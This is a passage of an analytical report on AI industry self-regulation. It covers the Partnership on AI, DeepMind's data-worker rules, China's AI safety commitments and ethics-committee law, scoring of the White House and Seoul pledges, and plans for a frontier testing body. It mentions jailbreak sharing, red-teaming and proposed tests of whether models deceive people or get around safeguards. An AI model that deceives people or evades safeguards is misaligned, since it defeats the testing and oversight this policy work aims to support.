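The Partnership's case for its influence relies largely on people outside its membership. Its timeline, *Progress Through Partnership*, includes the AI Incident Database, which the Partnership launched in 2020 and which now holds more than 1,000 reports of AI failures. Like the chemical industry's emissions register, the database could help outsiders put pressure on individual companies. But the Partnership cannot make a company report its failures, so a firm with few entries may be careful or just secretive.

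In its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the White House cited the Partnership's advice on documenting machine-learning systems. The US Departments of Labor and State, among other bodies, cited its policy work in 2024. The Partnership also helped draft the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the European Union's AI Act.

The European work complicates Ochigame's charge, because an organisation funded largely by companies was helping to put a binding law into practice. It is unclear whether the Partnership made the code stricter or more lenient. If it made the code stricter, its members might face more restraint from European regulators than the Partnership itself has ever imposed.

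### DeepMind's data workers

The strongest candidate for a change in members' conduct is the treatment of workers who prepare data for AI. These workers label images, clean up text and check models' answers, often for low pay and far from the companies that use their work. The Partnership held workshops on their conditions in 2020 and published recommendations in 2021. DeepMind then worked with the Partnership's staff to turn the recommendations into company rules. Jindal (2022) describes the result in *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer*.

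DeepMind's research teams now had to submit their plans for such work to reviewers from five parts of the company, including its legal, security and ethics teams. The new guidelines told them to:

- pay every worker more than the local living wage;
- try out a small version of the project first;
- choose workers suited to the task;
- give clear, tested instructions;
- set up regular communication with the workers.

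Teams could depart from some of these guidelines with a strong justification, but not from the requirements to pay a living wage and to give workers a way to contact the researchers. DeepMind also stopped teams from rejecting large batches of work without a reason, a practice that can cost workers their wages, and used suppliers only in places where workers would receive cash rather than vouchers.

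The rules were difficult to apply because some of the online platforms that supply workers reveal only a worker's country, so researchers had to use a national average. Suppose the living wage is $9 an hour in a country's capital and the national average is $5. A team that pays slightly more than $5 has followed DeepMind's instructions, but a worker in the capital still earns almost $4 an hour less than the living wage there.

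DeepMind clearly changed its practice, and much of the new practice came from the Partnership. DeepMind's leaders went ahead even though some researchers worried about the extra cost and time. This is the closest any episode in the Partnership's record comes to a company accepting an inconvenience because of the Partnership's advice.

The case still falls short on the four questions. The Partnership took a position on how companies should treat a type of worker, not on an identifiable product or contract. Buying labelled data comes before deployment, and Jindal gives no example of an AI system that DeepMind cancelled, delayed or released under new conditions. Projects that failed the review might have been delayed, but there is no public count of them.

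DeepMind also had its own reasons to act. Its existing ethics committee followed rules for research volunteers, who must be free to drop out. Those rules did not suit people doing paid tasks, so the company was already looking for guidance when it turned to the Partnership's paper. Its leaders expected common rules to save researchers' time and produce better data, which would reduce costs in the long run. Without the Partnership, DeepMind would probably have written some rules anyway, though perhaps with less attention to workers' pay.

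It is also uncertain how long the change lasted and how much it helped. Jindal acknowledged that it was too early to assess the effect on workers and hoped to get their views later. The Partnership's anniversary timeline records DeepMind's adoption of the recommendations in 2022, but not whether the company has kept to them since.

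## National industry associations and their ethics committees

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a prominent Chinese association, works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whereas the Partnership on AI has no government backing. The ministry's backing might help the AIIA restrain its members, since the American nuclear operators' institute owed some of its influence to a regulator that could act on its findings.

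### An alliance close to the state

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the ministry, is the alliance's secretariat, and CAICT's president is its secretary-general. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that CAICT officials led the working groups that wrote recommendations and an Industry Self-Discipline Joint Pledge in 2019 and 2020. A state institute therefore organises much of the alliance's work, although companies sign its promises.

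Singer reports that those recommendations became the foundation of China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Because binding rules followed, the case does not fit the simplest version of the ethics-washing charge. The companies may still have shaped the rules in their own favour, or officials may have used the alliance to try out requirements they already planned to impose. A company that changes a product because of those rules is obeying the law, so the alliance deserves only indirect credit. A separate body, the ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, also hoped to influence policy with its draft guidelines.

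### The December 2024 commitments

On 24 December 2024, 17 companies signed the alliance's AI Safety Commitments. They included the large technology companies Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, the model developers DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax, and the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom. SenseTime and Megvii, both known for face recognition, also signed.

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) consist of six promises, each of which leaves something important to the company.

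| What the company promises | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|
| Appoint a head of AI safety and a specialist team, and set "realistic" limits on risk | Where those limits lie |
| Have testers attack its models to find weaknesses before each release or update | Which results would stop a release |
| Protect training data from tampering, and encrypt and control access to users' data | How to detect tampering |
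| Monitor its hardware and software, and test them for security weaknesses | How often to test |
| Tell the public what its models can do, and their limits and risks | How much detail to give |
| Research the risks of new applications, such as agents, and share the findings | Which risks to study |

The promise to test before release comes closest to restraint. But a company could test a model, find a serious problem and release it anyway without breaking that promise. Doing so might break the first promise, which also covers measures to reduce risks, but only by a standard the company had set itself.

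The international commitments that companies made in Seoul in May 2024 put more emphasis on this point. Signatories agreed to identify dangerous levels of capability and plan what they would do if a model reached them. Singer suggests that such red lines looked too restrictive to a Chinese government that wanted to show it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. The Chinese text does include a line on safety measures for open-source models, which matters because a developer cannot recall a model that other people have downloaded.

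### What the signatories disclosed

According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they organised their safety teams and which data they used to evaluate models. It also encouraged them to share their methods for assessing risk, and pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies as examples.

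In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices on a public website, covering subjects such as safety teams, attack testing and emergency response. If each practice came from one company, they disclosed an average of between two and three each, although each had made six promises. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* judged the entries "relatively generic" and found little detail about individual companies. By then five more companies had signed, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo, for a total of 22.

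The same month, a newer body called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) published a revised version of the commitments. CnAISDA is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that includes CAICT. Its *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) kept the first five promises the same. It added to the sixth a duty to assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk settings, and removed the mention of agents and robots. A seventh promise covers international cooperation and public education.

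It is unclear whether every company accepted the revised text. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that DeepSeek was missing from the second round, but Concordia AI described the five newcomers as joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek.

CAICT announced in July 2025 that it would use disclosure, testing and verification to put the commitments into practice. Six months later, its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (a research report on AI safety governance, 2026) still described checking that the disclosures were true as something the industry could do in future.

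CAICT, working through the alliance with more than 30 organisations, has already built a safety test with over a million items and more than 20 methods of attack. If it published each company's results, customers and journalists could compare the signatories, as researchers compared chemical plants. The January 2026 report instead gives results for the industry as a whole. CAICT found, for example, that language models gave false or unfounded answers at least 10% of the time, and that models that handle several media, such as text and images, did so at least 30% of the time.

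The same report names OpenAI and Anthropic models when it describes dangerous behaviour in experiments, while nearly all its examples from Chinese signatories are of good practice. The difference may partly reflect how much foreign research was available to cite. But CAICT also thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile for their help with the report, and an association that relies on its members' cooperation has a reason not to embarrass them.

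### No procedure for penalties

The commitments contain no procedure for complaints, fines or expulsion. Signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but the text does not explain what stakeholders should do if they find a broken promise. CAICT's January 2026 report mentions no action against any signatory.

The alliance has no procedure for punishing members, so the absence of formal cases does not show whether the companies kept their promises. A company considering a profitable but risky release therefore faces no formal penalty from the alliance. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence issued its 2017 guidelines on similar terms.

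Informal pressure may matter more in China. Singer argues that the ministry's backing gives the commitments particular weight, because industry initiatives there usually follow government priorities. A company that needs the ministry's goodwill might change a product after a private conversation with CAICT, and outsiders would probably not learn of it. But CAICT has not described any checks on the companies that signed its commitments comparable to the nuclear operators' institute's inspections of individual plants.

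### SenseTime and Megvii

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put SenseTime, Megvii and 26 other Chinese organisations on its Entity List, which restricts their business with American firms. Fortune (2021) quotes the official reason, that the companies had played a part in "human rights violations and abuses". Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Entities to the Entity List* (2019) lists eight companies and 20 government bodies. The government bodies include the public security bureau of Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghur minority, and 18 of its local bureaus.

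SenseTime (2019) replied that it obeyed the law wherever it operated and that it had been "actively developing our AI code of ethics". The code was apparently unfinished, so it is unlikely to have restrained the sales that led to the listing. Obeying local law was also a weak assurance, since some of the alleged abuses were by the local police.

SenseTime later went further, claiming that its technology had "never been applied for any unethical practices" (The Wire China, *Banned But Not Broken*, 2020). If its managers believed this, an ethics committee that shared their view would have had no past contract to object to. The American allegation and the company's denial cannot both be right, but neither includes an example of a sale that an ethics body stopped. Better evidence of restraint would be a named police contract that SenseTime or Megvii turned down on its committee's advice, preferably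 confirmed by someone outside the company. Microsoft has described a refusal of this kind, although it did not name the customer.

The American penalty also had limits. SenseTime's lawyers concluded that it applied only to the subsidiary Beijing SenseTime, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2021), although the company said it had introduced export controls across the whole group. SenseTime reported sales of $530 million in 2020, the first full year after the penalty, and face-recognition technology was its largest source of income.

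Three of the eight listed companies, SenseTime, Megvii and the speech-recognition company iFlytek, signed the alliance's commitments five years later. None of the six commitments limits whom a signatory may sell to. A company could keep all of them while supplying face recognition to the police in Xinjiang, as long as it tested the software, secured the data and disclosed the risks. The commitments are also vague about which companies in a corporate group they cover. A Shanghai SenseTime company signed, and it is unclear from the text whether its commitments extend to Beijing SenseTime.

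An association guided by the state is poorly placed to restrain members that sell to the state. The alliance might help the ministry restrain a careless chatbot developer, but it has much less reason to tell a member not to sell to the police.

### From voluntary committees to a legal duty

Many companies in China must now have an ethics committee, whereas American companies can create or dissolve one as they please. The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), in force since December 2023, require a committee at any organisation whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas.

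In April 2026, ten government departments jointly issued more detailed rules for AI, as Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported. The rules cover AI research and development that may pose ethical risks to, for example, human dignity, health or public order. A draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that the final version dropped this qualification.

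Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial translation, which sets out the procedure:

1. The head of a project submits its plan to the committee, including the algorithms, data, intended users and risks. An organisation without an adequate committee must use an outside review centre.
2. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, approve it with changes or reject it.
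3. If the project is on a government list of sensitive work, outside experts examine it again, and the committee must base its final decision on their opinion.
4. The committee reviews approved projects at least once a year, or every six months for those on the list, and can suspend or end them.

The voting rules make it easier to block a project than to approve one. A committee has at least seven members, five of whom must attend, and two-thirds of those present must approve a project. At a meeting of five, two opponents can stop it. A Chinese project that needs review cannot legally begin until the committee agrees, whereas OpenAI's safety committee, to stop a release, has to reverse a decision the chief executive has already made.

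These committees therefore have binding power, which the internal committees at Google, Microsoft and IBM lack. The 2023 rules allow penalties for organisations that skip a review, exceed what the committee approved or obstruct its work. This gives committee members some protection against managers who want a quick approval. The members themselves can face penalties for falsifying documents or neglecting their duties.

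Companies still have considerable influence. At least some committee members must come from other organisations, but the rules do not specify who appoints them, so management presumably does. If managers who want approvals choose the committee, it may rarely use its power to refuse. Companies are also mainly responsible for investigating their own violations.

Only three kinds of project need a second examination by outside experts: systems that join people and machines in ways that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; systems that can sway public opinion or mobilise people; and highly autonomous decision-making systems where safety or health is at risk. Even these projects may skip the second examination if another licensing process already covers their ethics, as can happen with generative AI. Police face recognition is not a separate category on the list. A committee at SenseTime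 or Megvii would have grounds to object to a system that singled out an ethnic minority, because it must consider discrimination and privacy. But it might have to oppose its employer and a government customer without the support of an outside review.

If such a committee did reject a project, the rejection would be due partly to the law, which created the committee and made its decision binding, and partly to the committee's own judgement. The committee has to decide, for instance, whether a project's risks are in reasonable balance with its benefits, and committees at two companies could reach different answers about similar products.

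Companies must register their committees on a government platform and file annual reports there, but the rules do not require them to publish individual decisions, so outsiders may not learn of them.

Much also depends on standards that officials had not yet written when the rules came out. CAICT, which runs the voluntary commitments, was one of two institutes planning to draft them, on subjects such as risk assessment and the committees. It was also considering opening a review centre, so it could end up writing the standards for compulsory reviews and conducting some of those reviews.

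In May 2026 the ministry started a pilot programme to work out how reviews should work in practice, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The programme covers provinces and cities that host national AI pilot zones. If the ministry publishes how many projects committees reject or suspend, researchers will have a figure that Microsoft omits from its own reports.

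## Scoring whether companies kept joint pledges

CAICT asked the companies that signed the Chinese alliance's commitments what they had done, but did not publish a score for each company. Researchers elsewhere have scored AI companies on two other sets of promises that governments brokered. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House about the safety and security of their models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists promises that companies first made at a summit in South Korea in May 2024. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and managing severe risks from their most capable models.

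Both sets of promises were voluntary, and no organisation had the power to penalise a company that broke them. They therefore show how well companies keep joint promises without enforcement.

### From a promise to a score

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the original text. They scored all 16 companies on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores.

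One commitment was to protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The text of the pledge yielded three indicators:

1. The company stores and works with the weights in "an appropriately secure environment".
2. It has a programme for detecting threats from insiders.
3. It limits access to people whose jobs require it.

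The researchers searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. A company earned a point only if a public document showed that it was doing what the indicator described. Anthropic earned two points out of three, or 67%. It earned the first by describing measures such as two-party controls, which stop an employee from acting alone, and the second because its safety policy mentioned an insider-risk programme. It missed the third because the policy described tools for managing access but did not specify that they restricted access to the weights.

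| Company | Secure storage | Insider threats | Limited access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Amazon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| Google | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| Each of the other 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The 16 companies earned eight of the 48 available points, an average of 17%.

Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. The whole team then discussed the rest. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so the scores involved a lot of judgement. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the pledges.

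### How the White House signatories scored

The average score across all the commitments was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of the 30 points), and Apple lowest, with 13%. Small differences between companies mean little. For example, Microsoft's score is 83% in the study's text, the same as OpenAI's, but 73% in its table of individual scores.

Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%. But Wang and colleagues gave full marks to companies that did not make such material. Anthropic received four points this way, which added 13 percentage points to its total. The seven companies that made audio or images averaged 84%, still higher than for any other commitment.

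Some points were easy to earn. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them market those models. All 16 got a point for joining a forum on safety standards, because they all belonged to a consortium that a US government agency had set up. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

The promise to protect children was so broad that the researchers gave credit for any constructive step. Meta earned the point by working with child-protection groups, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company could therefore get credit for a promise while other parts of its business worked against that promise.

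### What public documents can reveal

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its model weights well and say little about it to avoid helping thieves. The need for secrecy only partly excuses a zero, though, because at least one company disclosed enough to satisfy each of the three indicators.

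Adobe, for example, tested its image generator, Firefly, by attacking it to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. The company received no point for internal red-teaming because it was unclear which risks the tests covered. Adobe may have tested for all the risks in the pledge or very few of them.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, leaves spending on protecting model weights out of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) because companies rarely disclose it. Failing to disclose this spending therefore has no effect on a company's score in the index, although saying nothing about model weights lowers its score in the other assessment.

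Publishing more does not solve the problem if nobody can check the claims. Salesforce credited itself with encouraging outsiders to report flaws, but Wang and colleagues did not award the point because the company had not specified that its reward programme covered AI systems. They could find this mismatch by reading the documents, but the same method would not have revealed a false description of a security system.

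None of the 30 indicators covers whether a company delayed or cancelled a release, so even perfect disclosure would leave out what matters most for judging restraint.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul pledge was easier to check because it required companies to produce a document by the Paris AI summit in February 2025. They also promised to halt models that presented extreme risks. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio especially welcomed this promise but thought regulation would have to back it up.

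*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, included 11 published frameworks shortly after the deadline, one of them a draft from xAI. The Midas Project (2025), which monitors AI companies, found that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not fully met the pledge. Both companies are on METR's list, which recorded whether a framework existed, whereas the Midas Project checked whether companies had done everything they promised.

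By the end of 2025 the number of frameworks had risen only to 12. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung, which also signed in Seoul, appear in neither group. In June 2026, nearly 16 months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published a framework.

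These were clear failures to keep a promise, and the companies faced no formal penalty.

### How good the frameworks are

A company can meet the deadline with a framework that commits it to very little. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave less credit for commitments that said "may" than for those that said "will". Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing provisions on each point would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised much more without devising new provisions.

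The frameworks were often unclear about who could stop a release. Most companies kept wide discretion over whether to pause development, and seven of the 12 frameworks did not mention internal audit. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped write its framework. Companies with less capable models may also find it easier to make ambitious promises, because they are less likely to have to act on them.

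The Future of Life Institute published the newest of these assessments, its index, in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received a B− on safety frameworks, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | White House pledges | Text of safety frameworks | Safety practices generally, including frameworks |
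| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Method | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0 to 100% | 37 indicators, which experts weigh as they see fit |
| Evidence | Companies' publications | The frameworks alone | Public documents, press reports and a company survey |
| Result | Average of 52% | Median of 18% | Overall grades from C+ to F |

The fall from 52% to 18% does not mean companies got worse. Wang and colleagues looked for any adequate evidence that a company had kept a promise, while Stelling and colleagues compared the promises with an ideal they admit is aspirational.

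The institute's grades also reflect the views of the experts who gave them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of them are prominent voices on the dangers of advanced AI. Mistral complained that the index penalises companies whose customers can download a model and add their own safety controls. The objection may be fair for some grades, but it does not explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised.

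### Promises that companies weakened

xAI published its draft framework in February 2025, with specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July it released a model called Grok 4, whose results in cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. It released the model without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although it had committed to sharing its evaluations. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained the thresholds. It also dropped a promise to have outsiders test the company's safeguards.

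This case comes close to a direct test of restraint because it involves a particular product and a written limit, and the limit did not hold the product back. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the change. xAI could reply that the framework was still a draft or that the thresholds were badly chosen, but a company that discovers a mistake can explain why it changed course.

Larger developers have also retreated from their pledges. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind has effectively abandoned its earlier commitments to pause, and OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. Meta and Anthropic have weakened their promises to pause.

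A joint pledge should make it easier for a company to hold back, since its rivals have promised to do the same. Companies that make their restraint depend on competitors' behaviour evidently do not trust the pledge to restrain those competitors. Their caution is understandable when signatories can miss the deadline without penalty.

### Pressure from investors

Shareholders might supply some of the pressure that the pledges lack. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) describes a campaign in which 64 investors, who manage $11.3 trillion between them, have pressed technology companies to be more open about AI ethics. Since 2022, 52 of the 76 companies they contacted have responded in some way, and 31 have agreed to a meeting.

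The investors had the most trouble engaging the largest companies. Of the five biggest technology companies, only Microsoft actively engaged with them, while Amazon, Apple, Google's parent company and Meta all had poor records. A very large company with ample cash and loyal shareholders can probably safely ignore such a request, even from large funds.

In the campaign's first phase, from 2022 to 2024, 19 of the 44 companies that investors had approached published their first AI principles. Among 100 companies that the World Benchmarking Alliance has followed since 2020, the number with published principles rose from 14 in 2020 to 15 in 2021 and 30 by early 2023.

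The campaign probably had some effect, since a few companies privately confirmed that it had prompted or sped up their decision to publish AI principles. But it launched only in September 2022, so some of the companies in the early 2023 count may have published their principles before any investor contacted them. ChatGPT's release that November also gave technology companies a new reason to state their position on AI. The alliance describes the link between the campaign and the companies' decisions as a correlation.

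The newer principles may also have been less demanding. Among companies with published principles, the share whose principles explicitly covered human rights fell from 60% to 53% between 2023 and 2024. Nintendo has no separate AI policy but publicly avoids using generative AI to design its games, and an index of published principles would not count this restraint.

Investors may have more influence when they object to a particular product, as OpenAI's did to adult mode.

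### Did signing change what companies did?

The White House scores alone are not enough to answer this question, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. The researchers looked for actions taken since the beginning of 2023, half a year before the first pledges. Their sources even include two Meta pages from 2022, on climate change and on training students in AI. A company could therefore earn points for work it had begun before it signed.

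The order in which companies signed also suggests that many promised to do what they were already doing. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 42.5% for the eight that signed in September. The two extra months are unlikely to explain such a large gap, because both groups had at least 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pledges fit the first group's existing business better. In the chemical industry, heavier polluters were more likely to join Responsible Care, whereas the better-scoring AI companies signed first, possibly because the White House approached the leading developers first.

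Some changes followed the pledge. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing. This went beyond their existing practice, because the institute did not exist when they signed the pledge. But giving testers access is not the same as delaying a release, and the creation of the institute may have mattered more than the earlier promise to share information.

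The Seoul pledge is more likely to have changed something, at least in companies' written policies. Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety frameworks in 2023, before the summit. But xAI's draft appeared in the month of the deadline, and smaller signatories such as Naver and G42 might never have written a framework without the pledge. Later revisions are harder to attribute to Seoul, because companies were also preparing for new laws in the European Union and the United States.

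Signing alone seems to have done little. Z.ai signed the Seoul pledge and Alibaba Cloud did not, but neither has published a framework and both received a D− for that part of the index. Mistral signed and DeepSeek did not, and both failed. Four companies are too few to prove that signing alone makes little difference.

A framework can restrain a company that takes it seriously, as OpenAI's did when the company slowed work on Astra. But that framework predates the Seoul summit, so the delay is evidence that written thresholds can work, not that the joint pledge did.

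California has since added a penalty that the summit lacked. A state law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is small for a frontier company, and it is easier to prove that a company broke a precise promise than a vague one. The law could therefore make companies more careful to keep their promises but also give them a reason to promise less.

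## Safety bodies run by the frontier AI companies

No organisation was responsible for checking whether companies kept the White House and Seoul pledges. The leading developers have their own association, the Frontier Model Forum, and in 2026 three of its members began planning a second body to set common standards for testing and auditing AI models. They based the idea on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. But the plan that emerged in September leaves out government oversight, the source of FINRA's power over those firms.

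### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026 that it is a non-profit with the tax status of an American trade association and a policy against lobbying (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

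The Frontier Model Forum's three tasks are to identify good practices and support standards, advance safety research, and help companies and governments share information. By June 2026 it had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations. Its *Updates* page lists short papers from early 2025 on how to report tests for biological risks and on thresholds, the levels of capability at which a company promises to take extra precautions.

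According to a 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company that wants to join must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them on a large scale. It must publicly acknowledge the risks, publish its guidelines for managing them and promise at least three years of funding. It must also have safety reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment".

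The condition about safety reviews concerns deployments, so it is more relevant to restraint than the Partnership on AI's general principles. But a company can meet it without ever delaying a model. The page mentions no fines and no procedure for expelling a member whose reviews have become a formality. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all still members in June 2026, although the Future of Life Institute found that each had loosened its safety promises. The conditions require so little that these changes may not have broken them.

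#### Sharing warnings

The Forum's main practical achievement is an agreement to share information, which all its members signed in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that the companies' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what it should cover. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three subjects:

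- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards);
- attempts by outsiders to manipulate a model or gain access to it;
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, so a private warning can protect both companies' users. By February 2026, members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It planned to try sharing information with companies outside the Forum.

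A warning like this could lead a company to delay a release or add a safeguard, but the Forum has not identified any model that a company changed in response to one. It says only that the information "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer. The Forum has not published the full agreement, and a commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* could not find out whether or how the Forum would enforce it. The commenter thought the secrecy might be useful, because a company's lawyers could be more willing to show alarming research to competitors than to the public.

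Sharing is voluntary. Companies have good reasons to warn each other about a common attacker, and they lose little by doing so. They have much less reason to reveal a danger that might lead a regulator to stop a valuable product. In a May 2026 paper, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) asked for clearer legal protection to encourage developers to share what they know, including with government agencies.

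The Forum is not known to have taken a position on a particular release, so it doesn't meet the first condition for restraint. It was probably never meant to take such positions. Meserole told Congress that building on existing channels would be "faster and more effective than standing up new institutions from scratch", but he was talking about sharing information, not testing models. Within six weeks, the head of Google DeepMind had proposed a new institution to do the testing.

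### Government intervention in June 2026

The proposal followed a month in which the US government forced changes to two companies' releases. It used export controls to block foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return. OpenAI hoped to avoid the same treatment, so it initially offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public in early July, after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department.

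Anthropic and OpenAI both considered the government's actions excessive, but those actions almost certainly changed two specific deployments within weeks.

But the government had no settled procedure for doing this. An executive order in June had created a voluntary scheme for federal evaluators to examine models. Koonin, in a paper on AI regulation, notes that the order explicitly ruled out treating it as authority for compulsory licences. A company that faced no formal requirement could therefore have its product frozen a week later. This gave developers a commercial reason, besides any concern about safety, to want a regular system of testing.

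### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his plan on 14 July. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called for a standards body under federal oversight, with most of the money coming from industry. It would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and regularly updates them. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", including foreign models and those that anyone can download.
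2. The developer voluntarily gives the body access to the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous skills in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. It also checks whether the model tries to deceive people or get around its safeguards.
4. The developer and the body deal with any critical weaknesses that appear after release.
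5. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a condition for deploying a frontier model in the United States.

The body would at first consult the developers about the tests. Later it would write its own tests and keep them secret, because a company that knows the questions can train a model to pass without making it safer. Frontier companies would also face pressure to publish technical details, vet key employees and spend enough on safety research.

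According to Axios, most of the board's members would be independent of the industry. Hassabis told Axios he wanted the body running before the end of the year. If the dangers became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

The fifth step matters most for restraint, because until then a company could skip the test or ignore a bad result. Even afterwards, the test would apply only to models a company wanted to release, so a developer could keep using a dangerous system internally. Hassabis also gives a maximum time for testing, "up to 30 days", but no minimum.

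Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block unsafe models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis agreed on outside testing before release and on a body that could limit access to systems it considered too dangerous.

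### How the plan lost its government overseer

The US government was working on something similar. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, cites unnamed sources saying that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator. It would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, as FINRA does. President Trump's chief of staff was reviewing the plan, which the president had not yet seen. The sources did not explain how the regulator would test models or who would pay for it.

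It was also unclear what role the SEC would have, since OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies at the time. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November gave the SEC authority over what the company tells investors, but not over the safety of its models.

The government's plan then stalled. Stan reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The fullest account of what followed is a Chinese-language article, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), which summarises reporting by The Information, an American technology news site. According to 李, the draft stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

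#### What the companies have confirmed

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal. Amodei had called three days earlier for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The three companies had started talking before then, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*.

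#### What unnamed sources add

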